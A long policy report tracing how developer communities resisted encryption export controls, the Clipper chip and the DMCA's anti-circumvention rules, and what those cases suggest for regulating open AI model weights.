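# How developer communities have defeated or shaped technology regulation, and what this predicts for limits on open AI weights

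## How rules reach code, and how developers fight them

Since the early 1990s governments have repeatedly tried to limit what software people may write, publish or install, and programmers, security researchers and hobbyists have organised against many of those limits. The disputes have covered encryption, the digital locks on DVDs, software patents, website blocking, hacking tools, Wi-Fi router software and, most recently, age checks in operating systems. Legislators or courts threw out some of the rules. Others survived in a changed form, or with an exemption for freely shared software, and a few are in force almost as written. A similar dispute is now under way over AI models that anyone can download, and writers on that subject often cite the older cases.

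Much of the software in those cases is open source, which means that its licence lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it. Open-source projects publish their source code, the text that programmers write and read and that a compiler turns into instructions for the machine. Slater (2026) points out in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that the original developer generally cannot withdraw the licence's permissions from people who have already downloaded a copy.

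The legal scholar Lessig (1999), in *The Limits in Open Code*, expected governments to control online behaviour by controlling code, since a program's design determines what its users can do. But he thought this power depended on who owned the code. A company that keeps its source secret can build in whatever function an official demands, and users will struggle to find it, let alone remove it, whereas users of open source can see the function and replace it. Lessig's example was a French request that Netscape, then a leading browser company, change the encryption between browsers and websites so that the authorities could read the traffic. Netscape reportedly answered that it could do very little, because it had opened the browser's source and anyone who disliked a French version could use another. Lessig claimed only that open code reduces a government's power. How far it does so depends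 a good deal on where the government applies the rule.

### Where a rule takes hold

Governments can regulate the writing of code, though they now seldom ban a kind of program outright. *Expressive Software Development* (Silva, 2026) describes a shift in the United States from banning certain code to dictating how code is designed. For example, a 2016 Senate proposal would have let courts order companies to develop ways to unlock their customers' encrypted data.

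Rules can also reach code when developers publish it. Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how go abroad or to foreign nationals. In the 1990s, US controls covered encryption programs, and even disclosing an algorithm to a foreigner counted as an export.

A regulator can also set conditions on the sale of a device rather than regulate the programmer. Such conditions can affect firmware, the built-in software that operates a device's hardware. If a router maker must guarantee that a radio stays within legal limits, the cheapest way to comply may be to lock out all firmware except its own, even firmware that never changes the radio settings.

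Rules can also target hosting and distribution. Post's *Internet Infrastructure and IP Censorship* describes how the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a US bill of 2011, would have acted against foreign websites through court orders to internet access providers, companies that register domain names, and financial intermediaries. Finally, rules can restrict use. US copyright law forbids people to bypass the lock that controls access to a film, even on a disc they own. A large buyer can get a similar effect by refusing to install something. According to *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), the US Department of Defense once considered banning open source in its own work, and a study commissioned by the department advised against a ban.

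A government can enforce a rule without reaching each developer by acting through chokepoints, which are intermediaries such as manufacturers, hosts, app stores and big buyers. *Internet Points of Control* describes an early turn towards them. Authorities at first mainly pursued the people who posted or received illegal material. Pennsylvania then allowed its attorney general to obtain court orders requiring internet access providers to block particular sites for everyone in the state. For software maintained by scattered volunteers, a chokepoint may be the only practical target, because there may be no company to fine.

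It also matters whether a rule was meant for developers. The 1990s export controls explicitly targeted encryption software. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 caught volunteers by accident. It required operating system providers to ask a user's age when setting up an account, and some volunteer-made systems have no central accounts. Slater observes that such a duty makes sense for iOS or Windows, where one identifiable company runs the whole process. Legislators who have caught volunteers by mistake can exempt them and keep most of what they wanted, but those who think the code itself is the danger have much less room to do that.

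### Five ways to resist

Lobbying, which includes written comments to agencies, draws the least attention. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported on downloadable AI models. Mozilla, GitHub, Microsoft, Meta and many advocacy groups had urged it to consider only "marginal risk", the risk that releasing a model adds to what closed models and older technology already pose. The agency based its analysis on that test and noted the broad agreement among commenters. Lobbying also won changes to California's age law. Slater worries about who can do this work, because it takes people with both technical and legal expertise who can follow a bill through a legislature, and bills of this kind keep coming.

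Lawsuits in the United States have relied on the argument that code is speech, so the First Amendment protects publishing software. Judges have largely accepted this, but they have been much less willing to strike down particular rules, because a program also does something when a computer runs it, and a government may have good reasons to restrict what the program does. Silva adds that the argument developed in response to bans on sharing source code and fits poorly with newer laws that order developers to build something.

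Mass protest puts pressure on elected politicians, usually before a vote. The best-known example is the day in January 2012 when Wikipedia and many other sites blacked out their pages to protest SOPA. Protest probably works better when the threat can be explained to outsiders in one sentence, which is rarely possible with an agency's technical rules.

Engineers can instead supply evidence that a rule will not work, or will break something officials care about. Netscape answered the French with this kind of evidence. It can be decisive when officials have misunderstood the technology, but it is weaker when they already expect some evasion and would be content to stop only the people who do not try very hard to get around the rule.

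Finally, developers can openly refuse to comply. It's FOSS's *Ageless Linux Emerges to Protest OS-Level Age Verification Laws* describes a project that began in 2026 as such a protest. Companies can also threaten to leave a country. Silva notes that Signal, an encrypted messaging service, said it would leave France and Sweden rather than weaken its encryption. A volunteer with no assets in the country risks little by refusing, but a hardware maker that needs official approval for its next product can hardly do so.

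### Four outcomes, judged twice

This report uses four terms for outcomes. *Defeated* means the government drops the rule or a court strikes it down. *Rewritten* means the rule's substance changes. *Exempted* means the rule stands but does not apply to open source, and *upheld* means it stands largely intact.

Each result should be judged when the campaign ends and again some years later, because the two judgments often differ. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, contains a recent example. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration placed the most advanced closed AI models under export control, and in May the Trump administration rescinded the rule before its main obligations took effect. The rule would have counted as defeated that month, but the statute behind it remained, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used that statute to demand a licence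 for any foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

Bills can return too. The EARN IT Act, a US bill that critics saw as an indirect ban on strong encryption, failed in 2020 and again when it was reintroduced in 2022 and 2023. Even after a law passes, its most important effects may take years to appear. The British Parliament gave the government power in 2016 to require changes to encrypted products, but the order to Apple that made headlines came in 2025.

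### Who the developers are

"Developer communities" is a loose term for people who do not always want the same thing. Some are volunteers who maintain software in their spare time. Security researchers look for flaws in other people's products and need to be free to publish what they find. Foundations hold the money and trademarks of large projects and usually leave technical decisions to the programmers. Even these differ: the Apache Software Foundation is a charity under US tax law, while the Linux Foundation is a trade association. Then there are the firms that depend on shared code and pay staff to improve it. In a 2020 survey that Nobel and colleagues cite, 48.7% of the contributors who responded said that their employers paid them to contribute. (That is a share of people answering a survey, which may not match the share of the code.)

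A rule that inconveniences a company can make a volunteer quit. Opsahl, in *Recognizing Code as Speech is Vital*, raises the prospect of liability for a single pull request, the standard way to propose a change to a shared project. A company has lawyers to handle that risk, and it may not mind a burden that falls harder on smaller rivals. Non-commercial projects also disagree among themselves. While Ageless Linux was protesting the age laws, contributors to Ubuntu and Fedora, two widely used versions of Linux, were working out how to comply and still reveal as little as possible about users, according to It's FOSS's *How Linux and BSD Distros Are Responding to the New Age Verification Laws*.

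Firms are especially prominent in the AI dispute. Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter in summer 2026 supporting downloadable models. Nobel and colleagues read Meta's release of its Llama models as a commercial strategy to draw developers to Meta's designs and undercut competitors who charge for access. A company with such motives may still be right about the policy, but its interests differ from a hobbyist's.

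### What open weights are

An AI model turns inputs into outputs using its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training from huge quantities of examples. Open weights are published so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall weights after release. The same is true of open-source software, and it matters greatly to regulators. Hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual misusers, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host that a regulator could order to remove the files.

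In other respects weights are unlike source code. Nobody can tell what a model does by reading its billions of numbers, the way a programmer can by reading source code. People change a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples), which can also remove its safeguards. Most releases also leave out the data and code that produced the weights. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires code, data and parameters together, so many models that the press calls "open source" are only open-weight. Volunteers cannot easily make a leading model because training one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a large model often requires a commercial data centre, and the NTIA noted that this leaves a possible chokepoint even after the weights have spread.

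The main argument for applying the lessons of older disputes to AI is that model weights, like other software, are easy to copy. *Sovereign by necessity* gives the usual lesson of the encryption controls, which is that a government struggles to restrict software that people can copy at almost no cost. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges" and that governments should therefore regulate the hardware. Nobel and colleagues think the analogy with open-source software is misleading, partly because of the money and hardware behind AI, and partly because the threat from regulation is larger. Governments targeted narrow categories of code, such as strong encryption, and never came close to outlawing open source itself, whereas some AI proposals would in practice have ruled out the open release of the most capable models.

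Precedents can also mislead because people remember the victories. Reason's *Code Is Speech* (2013) says a court ruling for Daniel Bernstein, who challenged the encryption controls as a graduate student, "allowed developers to export cryptographic software". According to Silva, the appeals court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favour to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules first and the suit ended as moot. The legal scholar Kyle Langvardt, whom Silva quotes, found that in every comparable case except Bernstein's the courts had applied a test more forgiving to the government, and that the government had "never once failed" to pass it. Around the time the encryption controls were being lifted, US courts barred a magazine publisher from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. That program was as easy to copy as Bernstein's, so ease of copying cannot fully explain why the encryption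 controls ended.

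## Encryption: the Clipper chip and export controls, 1991–2000

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a key, the secret value used to scramble and unscramble them. Armies could send keys by courier, but a shop and a customer who had never met had no practical way to do this. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution, public-key cryptography, in which each person creates two mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT turned the idea into a practical system, RSA.

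By the early 1990s, ordinary personal computers could run encryption software, which worried US intelligence agencies. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, traces their attitude to the Second World War, when Allied codebreakers read German and Japanese messages and, he believes, shortened the war by years. US law went on treating encryption as a military technology. This bothered almost nobody for decades because, as *Regulating Contested Reality* (Technology's Stories) explains, few people outside government used it.

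### How the export controls worked

Encryption was on the US Munitions List, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department, which took its advice on encryption mainly from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Goods with both civilian and military uses, such as trucks, normally came under the Commerce Department, whose lighter rules also took account of whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere. Diffie and Landau explained in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002) that encryption was hard to classify as civilian or military because a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer looks exactly like one good enough to protect a top-secret message.

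Officials judged an encryption product largely by the length of its key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, agreed on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month, according to Diffie and Landau. DES, the official US encryption standard, had 56-bit keys, which made it 65,536 times harder to break. The government often refused to license it for export.

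The export rules applied to encryption tools rather than encrypted messages, so an American could legally send an encrypted letter to Paris but not the program that had encrypted it. Americans could use any encryption inside the United States, but the controls still weakened encryption there. *It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin 1996), a law professor's account written during the dispute, explains that software companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product and often sold everyone the weak one. Netscape did offer two versions of its browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for foreigners, but Windows 95 came with no encryption. Export licensing had much the same effect as a legal limit on what Americans could use, which Congress never voted to impose.

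The US government let people export a printed book that contained encryption source code, and it avoided claiming that print lacked First Amendment protection. But it required a licence to export the same code on a disk. It also treated posting code on the internet as an export, because foreigners could download it.

### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a microchip for telephones, as part of what it saw as a compromise. The public would get strong encryption that companies could freely export, and the police would still be able to listen in. The chip used key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of encryption keys so that the authorities can decrypt messages. Blaze (2011) recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA hurriedly drew up the plan after AT&T announced a DES-based device for encrypting phone calls. Officials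 persuaded AT&T to use Clipper instead, and in return the government agreed to buy a large number of the devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

Every Clipper chip had a serial number and its own secret key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury. When two people began a secure call, their chips agreed on an 80-bit session key for that call alone. Each chip then sent a 128-bit block, the Law Enforcement Access Field, encrypted with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips. The block contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to test whether the block was valid, and the session key, encrypted with the sending chip's secret key.

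Police with a wiretap order would record the call and use the family key to read the chip's serial number. They would take that number to the two agencies, get one part of the chip's key from each, and use the combined key to recover the session key and decrypt the conversation. Froomkin pointed out that once police had the chip's key, they could also decrypt every later call on that phone.

Buying a Clipper phone was voluntary. Congress had given the administration no power to control private encryption, so officials tried to spread Clipper through the government's own purchases. If federal agencies used Clipper, people who dealt with them would want compatible equipment, and large orders might lower the price.

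The plan had little support outside government. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history that openly sides with encryption's defenders, reports that NIST received 320 comments on it, of which two were favourable. The opponents included the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a new digital rights group, and the Cypherpunks, a mailing-list community of programmers who planned a boycott of AT&T. An online petition gathered more than 50,000 signatures. A group of 26 large computer companies also objected, including AT&T, even though it was building the phones. Many critics did not trust the government to hold the keys. Others, such as Senator Patrick Leahy, asked why any competent criminal would choose the one system that the police had announced they could decrypt. In a poll of March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

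Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories, then found a way to use the chip and shut the police out. The NSA had given him a sample of a related device and agreed that he could publish his results. Blaze noticed that a receiving chip did not have the caller's secret key, so it could not check whether the access block contained the session key. It could check only the block's 16-bit checksum. Such a checksum has 65,536 possible values, so someone trying random blocks would find one that passed after about that many attempts. The other phone would accept the fake block and the call would go ahead with the NSA's strong cipher, but police who intercepted it would recover nothing useful.

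The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page in June 1994. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's chief lawyer, later objected that the press had distorted it. *A history of backdoors* (2015) reprints a passage in which he said that Blaze's trick took considerable effort and cast no doubt on the security that Clipper gave its users. This is correct, but the chip's whole purpose was to give police access. The government had asked the public to give up some privacy for that purpose, and Blaze showed that the people the police most wanted to hear could escape while everyone else remained exposed. Blaze doubts that a sounder design would have saved Clipper. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves, and the plan required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip.

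### Escrow without the chip

By early 1995 industry analysts called Clipper dead, but the administration kept the idea of escrow. It offered to let companies export stronger encryption if government-certified private agents held the keys. Officials renamed the approach "key recovery" and promoted it partly as insurance for businesses that might lose their own keys.

Under the plan's draft conditions, which Froomkin lists, a company that wanted to export a program with keys of between 40 and 64 bits would have had to keep its source code secret, make the program stop working if a user altered it, and prevent it from communicating with unescrowed systems. An open-source program could not have met the first two conditions.

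In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to build key recovery into later ones. They had to show progress every six months or risk losing their licences. Eleven firms, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop the technology, which grew to more than fifty members. It is unclear how many of them were committed to key recovery. Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA Data Security, joined the alliance but within a year was attacking the policy in the *New York Times*.

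Key escrow also needed support from other governments, since few foreign customers would buy a product whose keys only the US government could obtain. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it, and the European Commission rejected it outright. That May, a group of cryptographers including Blaze and Diffie warned that a key-recovery network on the scale the police wanted would be very expensive and less secure than ordinary encryption. The administration let the policy lapse around the end of 1997. In this report's terms, key escrow was *defeated*, although the policy lasted about three years after Blaze's discovery.

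### PGP and the claim that code is speech

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt files and email with public keys. He hurried to finish it because Senator Joe Biden had added to a bill a clause that urged companies to keep their users' messages readable to the government. PGP went only to sites in the United States, but copies soon spread around the world, and early in 1993 the US Customs Service began to investigate Zimmermann for illegal export. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason, so no court decided whether putting a free program on an American site counted as exporting it.

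Other programmers sought a ruling on the export controls. In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked for permission to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a disk containing the source code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book to be exported but classified the disk as a defence article. Karn sued and lost in March 1996, when Judge Charles Richey in Washington ruled that whether exporting the disk was dangerous was a "political question", which judges leave to Congress and the president.

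Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, knew that the government allowed the export of hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a file but do not hide its contents. He wrote a small program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department said that he needed a licence to publish the code, and in February 1995 EFF announced that it was sponsoring a lawsuit challenging that requirement.

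The suit started the argument that code is speech. Bernstein's lawyers argued that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak. US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel in California agreed that source code is speech and found the munitions rules unconstitutional as applied to it. She objected that officials faced no deadline for deciding and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The administration had meanwhile moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules too, and Patel struck them down in 1997.

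On 6 May 1999 the government lost its appeal in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is protected expression and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. The full Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling on 30 September. By then the White House had promised the new rules that made the case moot.

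Peter Junger, who taught law in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a course website but worried that sharing them with foreign students might break the export rules. The Commerce Department told him that a book chapter containing the code could leave the country on paper but might need a licence in electronic form. In July 1998 a district judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that source code is "purely functional". The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in April 2000. It held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, even though code makes a machine do something as well as expressing ideas. The court did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider under the rules of January 2000.

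The litigation left standing one appellate opinion that source code is speech and none that struck down an export control. Judges could still uphold restrictions on code, as they did in Corley, the DVD case.

### From munition to retail product

In 1996 the case against the controls gained support from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. Congress had asked the council to study encryption policy, and the council appointed a panel of sixteen experts, many of them former officials. Thirteen received security clearances. The panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, that no law should ban any form of it within the country, and that the government should relax export controls step by step, though it did not recommend abolishing them. These findings surprised the administration's critics, who had expected the panel to back the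 administration. The panel also said that the public could debate encryption policy sensibly without classified information, which made it harder for officials to end an argument by hinting at secrets.

Industry groups supplied figures on foreign competition and the economic cost of export controls. In 1993 the Software Publishers Association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. By June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had found more than 500 foreign companies making or selling encryption in nearly 70 countries, with products about as good as American ones on average. A 1998 Economic Strategy Institute study projected that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The projection depended on how many customers would switch to foreign suppliers, and its range was so wide that it was only a rough guess.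 But the government had no persuasive estimate of its own, and Baker later remarked that nobody relies on the NSA for market research.

In November 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the Munitions List and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. Exporters still needed licences, and permission to export 56-bit products still depended on key recovery. In September 1998 the administration dropped the key recovery condition, freed 56-bit products from licensing and eased the limits on stronger encryption for uses such as banking and health records. By then, browsers were already using 128-bit keys for online shopping.

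Congress was by then close to acting. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill, which Representative Bob Goodlatte first introduced in 1996, would have removed most export limits and barred mandatory escrow. It eventually had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority of the 435 members but fewer than the two-thirds needed to override Clinton's threatened veto. In 1999 it passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. Before the full House could vote, the White House announced on 16 September that it would make similar changes itself. Diffie and Landau point out that by changing the regulations, the administration kept the power to control encryption, which a new law would have taken away.

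The new regulations, which took effect on 14 January 2000, let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length, usually after a single technical review. Companies still needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments or to supply custom equipment for national telephone networks, which were the NSA's main targets. Sanctioned countries remained off limits. The rewritten controls therefore still protected what the intelligence agencies valued most.

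The important change for programmers was a separate exception for "unrestricted encryption source code", meaning code that anyone may obtain and use. They could publish such code without applying for a licence, so in this report's terms open source was *exempted*. The exception ended the legal uncertainty around PGP and gave Bernstein and Junger most of what they had sued for, though by regulation rather than as a constitutional right.

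### Why the government gave way

PGP reached other countries within months of its release in 1991, but the controls lasted more than eight years after that. Froomkin thought in 1996 that the controls had failed to stop strong encryption from crossing borders but had kept any strong product from becoming the standard for ordinary people, whose software officials cared about most. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, quote Bruce McConnell, co-chair of Clinton's committee on encryption, as saying that PGP was "background noise" in policy discussions. Most people found it too difficult to use. According to Baker, the NSA also assumed that small developers would make mistakes it could exploit.

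Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from government, industry and privacy groups in 2021 to find out why key escrow had failed. Nearly all said industry mattered most, especially its argument that foreigners would refuse to buy American products with a US back door. Microsoft paid for much of the lobbying, mostly through trade associations, and technology companies also supported civil liberties groups. Baker thought privacy groups were far weaker without Silicon Valley behind them. Jim Dempsey, who worked for one such group, said the argument about foreign sales became almost immovable "whether that argument was true or not".

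The sample is small, with eleven people recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and several had spent the 1990s promoting the explanation they now favoured. One NSA official, Richard George, disagreed with the rest and named the court rulings as the main cause. McConnell recalled that the policy papers sent to the president never mentioned the cases as relevant to escrow. But escrow ended around 1997, before any appeals court had ruled, so his recollection is weak evidence about whether the cases influenced the export reforms of 1999.

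The courts probably had more influence on the separate exception for published source code. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the government four months before the White House gave way, and a further appeal could have taken the question to the Supreme Court. Diffie and Landau write that the government was delighted to escape that risk. Retail companies would have been content with the freedom to sell finished products. The lawsuits are a much better explanation for the source code exception, which removed the grounds for them. No document available here proves that officials wrote it for that reason, but no large exporter clearly needed it.

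The availability of foreign encryption mattered mainly because it strengthened the commercial argument. If customers could buy equivalent products from Israel or Germany, the controls cost American companies sales and gained the NSA little. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said that if foreigners were going to use encryption anyway, the government preferred them to use American products that it understood. Diffie and Landau also credit open source, since programmers abroad could add encryption to an open operating system even if its American distributors had left it out. The military also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies had a reason to include strong encryption.

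The biggest change between 1991 and 1999 was the rise of the commercial internet. Online shops and banks needed encryption that customers could trust, and the administration had based much of its economic policy on their growth. Gore, who made the announcement in 1999, was also about to run for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Activists had exposed the flaws in Clipper, brought the lawsuits and kept the issue in the news, but by the time they won, a large industry wanted the same things.

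### Whose victory it was

The first serious challenge to the settlement came after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. He found no support from the Bush administration or other members of Congress and dropped the idea within weeks. But the old rules had left security flaws behind. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many browsers and websites to fall back on the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, which engineers had never fully removed, and then steal passwords.

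In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024), a speech to security researchers, Signal president Meredith Whittaker argued that the liberalisation of 1999 was a real win but had not brought people privacy. In 1997 the Clinton administration had published a plan for internet commerce that endorsed advertising revenue and put no limits on the data companies could collect. When it liberalised encryption two years later, it left those companies to decide where to use it. They quickly protected card payments, because commerce depended on them. They did not build PGP's kind of protection into email, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message, and their advertising business gave them reasons not to. The government could then ask the companies for the data it wanted. Whittaker blames the campaigners of the 1990s for treating the state as the only threat and trusting the market.

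Whittaker also suggests that the security agencies may have accepted strong encryption because they expected to get data from companies instead, but admits having no hard proof. The secret NSA programme Bullrun, which worked with technology companies and also undermined encryption products, fits the theory. Whittaker dates the programme to 2000. Jarvis and Martin say its start date is unknown, although a British intelligence document from 2010 described a decade of such work.

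Bernstein (2024), now a professor and well-known cryptographer, replied that October in a blog post, *The sins of the 90s*. Bernstein mainly objects that Whittaker never shows how freeing encryption caused corporate surveillance. Bernstein argues that companies and governments were sharing data about people long before the 1990s, and that firms had strong reasons to collect it with or without encryption. Facebook, for example, grew while using unencrypted connections. Bernstein also denies that the activists overlooked companies, since the Cypherpunks had written about several kinds of threat. Bernstein warns that presenting encryption and privacy as a trade-off could discourage people from fighting surveillance, and calls for direct remedies such as laws against data collection and tools that do not depend on a central company.

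Bernstein has the better argument on causation. Online payments needed strong encryption, but tracking people to show them advertisements did not, so keeping the export controls would not have stopped it. Whittaker's point about control still holds. The reforms of 2000 allowed anyone to publish and use strong encryption, but most people used whatever their email provider or phone maker had chosen. Those companies made end-to-end encryption widespread only after 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance gave them a commercial reason to do so.

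## The DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks, from 1998

In October 1998, while the Clinton administration was relaxing its controls on encryption, Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which made it illegal to break some kinds of encryption. The act carried out two treaties of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. Film studios and record companies feared that a single buyer could send perfect copies of a work to thousands of people. Suing each copier was slow, so Congress included section 1201, which protects the digital locks that prevent copying.

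### What section 1201 forbids

The DMCA bans circumvention, which means bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. The text of the law, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, lists unauthorised descrambling and decryption as examples. People can break this ban without infringing copyright. For example, US law allows "fair use", such as quoting a film in a review, but a critic who decrypts a DVD to get the clip has still circumvented a lock.

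A separate ban prohibits making, importing, providing or offering to the public any technology that is designed mainly for circumvention, that has little other commercial purpose, or that the supplier markets for circumvention. It applies even if the supplier gives the tool away. The ban also covers tools for breaking copy controls, which let people open a work but not duplicate it. Breaking a copy control is itself legal, although the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* adds that what a person does next may infringe copyright.

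Congress wrote exceptions for programmers and researchers but attached demanding conditions. A programmer may break a lock to make a new program work with an existing one, and may share the means of doing so, but only for that purpose. An encryption researcher must first try to get permission, and a court will consider whether the researcher is a student, an employee or a trained specialist in the field. Someone testing a computer's security needs the owner's authorisation. These exceptions were little help to an outsider looking for flaws that a manufacturer did not want found.

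While Congress was drafting the act, critics warned of a "pay-per-use" society in which publishers could lock up everything. Congress responded with a system of temporary exemptions, as Judge Pillard (2024) recounts in *Green v. United States Department of Justice*. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt people whom the ban would stop from making lawful use of a particular class of works. The Librarian acts on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Petitioners must supply the evidence, and each exemption expires unless somebody asks to renew it.

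These exemptions lift only the ban on circumvention. Under the statute, they are not a defence to a charge of supplying circumvention tools. The Librarian can therefore let a blind reader unlock an e-book, but cannot let a programmer give that reader the software to do it.

### DeCSS and the Corley case

In 1997 the studios began releasing films on DVDs encrypted with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Makers of DVD players paid for a licence and received secret "player keys" that decrypted the films. The licence required them to keep the keys confidential and prevent users from copying a film to a hard drive. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed Windows player and extracted its keys. They used what they found to create DeCSS, a program that decrypts a DVD and saves the film as an ordinary file. According to the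 Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the evidence suggested that Johansen wanted to build a DVD player for Linux, an open-source operating system that had no licensed player.

Hundreds of websites were soon offering DeCSS. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, and some sites refused. One belonged to *2600*, a hacker magazine whose publisher, Eric Corley, had written an article about DeCSS and attached the code as evidence. Eight studios sued in January 2000 under the ban on tools. When Judge Lewis Kaplan in New York ordered Corley to take the program down, he obeyed but kept linking to other sites that had it, calling this "electronic civil disobedience".

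Programmers also copied DeCSS to make a point about speech. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, kept an online gallery of DeCSS in many forms, which became an exhibit at the trial. People printed the code on T-shirts and set it to music. The programmer Seth Schoen turned it into a long poem, which Reason describes as part of a worldwide wave of protest. A careful reader could reconstruct the program from the poem, so a judge who banned the program would have trouble explaining why the poem was legal.

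Kaplan ruled for the studios in August 2000, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his decision in November 2001. The appeals judges accepted, as the court in *Junger* had, that code is speech. But they thought a program differed from a recipe or a blueprint, because someone who understands none of it can run it with one click. The DMCA applied to DeCSS because the program unlocked DVDs, regardless of what a reader might learn from it. The court compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys, which would still be valid if some of the keys had slogans on them.

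This reasoning made the law much easier for the government to defend. If the law had targeted the ideas in the code, it would have had to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Because it targeted the code's function, it only had to serve a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Protecting films counted as a substantial interest. As for the burden on speech, Corley had not suggested any less restrictive way to stop instant worldwide distribution.

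Opponents of encryption controls had argued that restricting software was futile when anyone could copy it, but Kaplan treated easy copying as a reason for the ban. Copyright owners could once trace pirated books to a printing press and shut it down, but everyone who received DeCSS could pass on both the films and the program. "The process potentially is exponential rather than linear," he wrote. He therefore thought it reasonable to act against the distributor, even though there was only indirect evidence that DeCSS had helped anyone pirate a film. He knew the program was still widely available and hoped his order would at least deter others.

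Cases under other laws ended differently. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen with breaking into data he had no right to, and two courts acquitted him in 2003 because he had bought the DVDs. In California, the body that licensed CSS had sued people for revealing a trade secret by posting DeCSS. In 2004 an appeals court lifted an order against one of them, Andrew Bunner, because so many people already had the program that it was probably no longer a secret. Section 1201 does not require secrecy, so Corley could not use the wide copying as a defence.

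### A withdrawn paper and an arrest

In September 2000 a music industry group publicly invited people to defeat its proposed watermarks, hidden signals in a recording that would let players refuse unauthorised copies. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and several colleagues did so. Accepting a prize would have required them to keep their methods secret, so they gave up the chance of one and wrote a paper for a conference in April 2001. A record industry lawyer warned them that publishing it could lead to legal action under the DMCA, and they withdrew it.

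Felten sued, with EFF's help, for a ruling that researchers could publish such work. The industry replied that it had never meant to take him to court. He presented the paper that August. In November a judge dismissed the case, so the next researcher to receive such a letter would have no precedent to rely on.

In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in Las Vegas, where he had just spoken about e-book security at a hacker conference. His Moscow employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed the restrictions from Adobe e-books, so that a buyer could move a book to another computer or have software read it aloud. The program was legal in Russia. Programmers protested in several American cities. Adobe had reported ElcomSoft to the FBI, but within a week it called for Sklyarov's release. Prosecutors continued the case. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in custody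 and could not go home until December, when he agreed to testify in the case against his employer.

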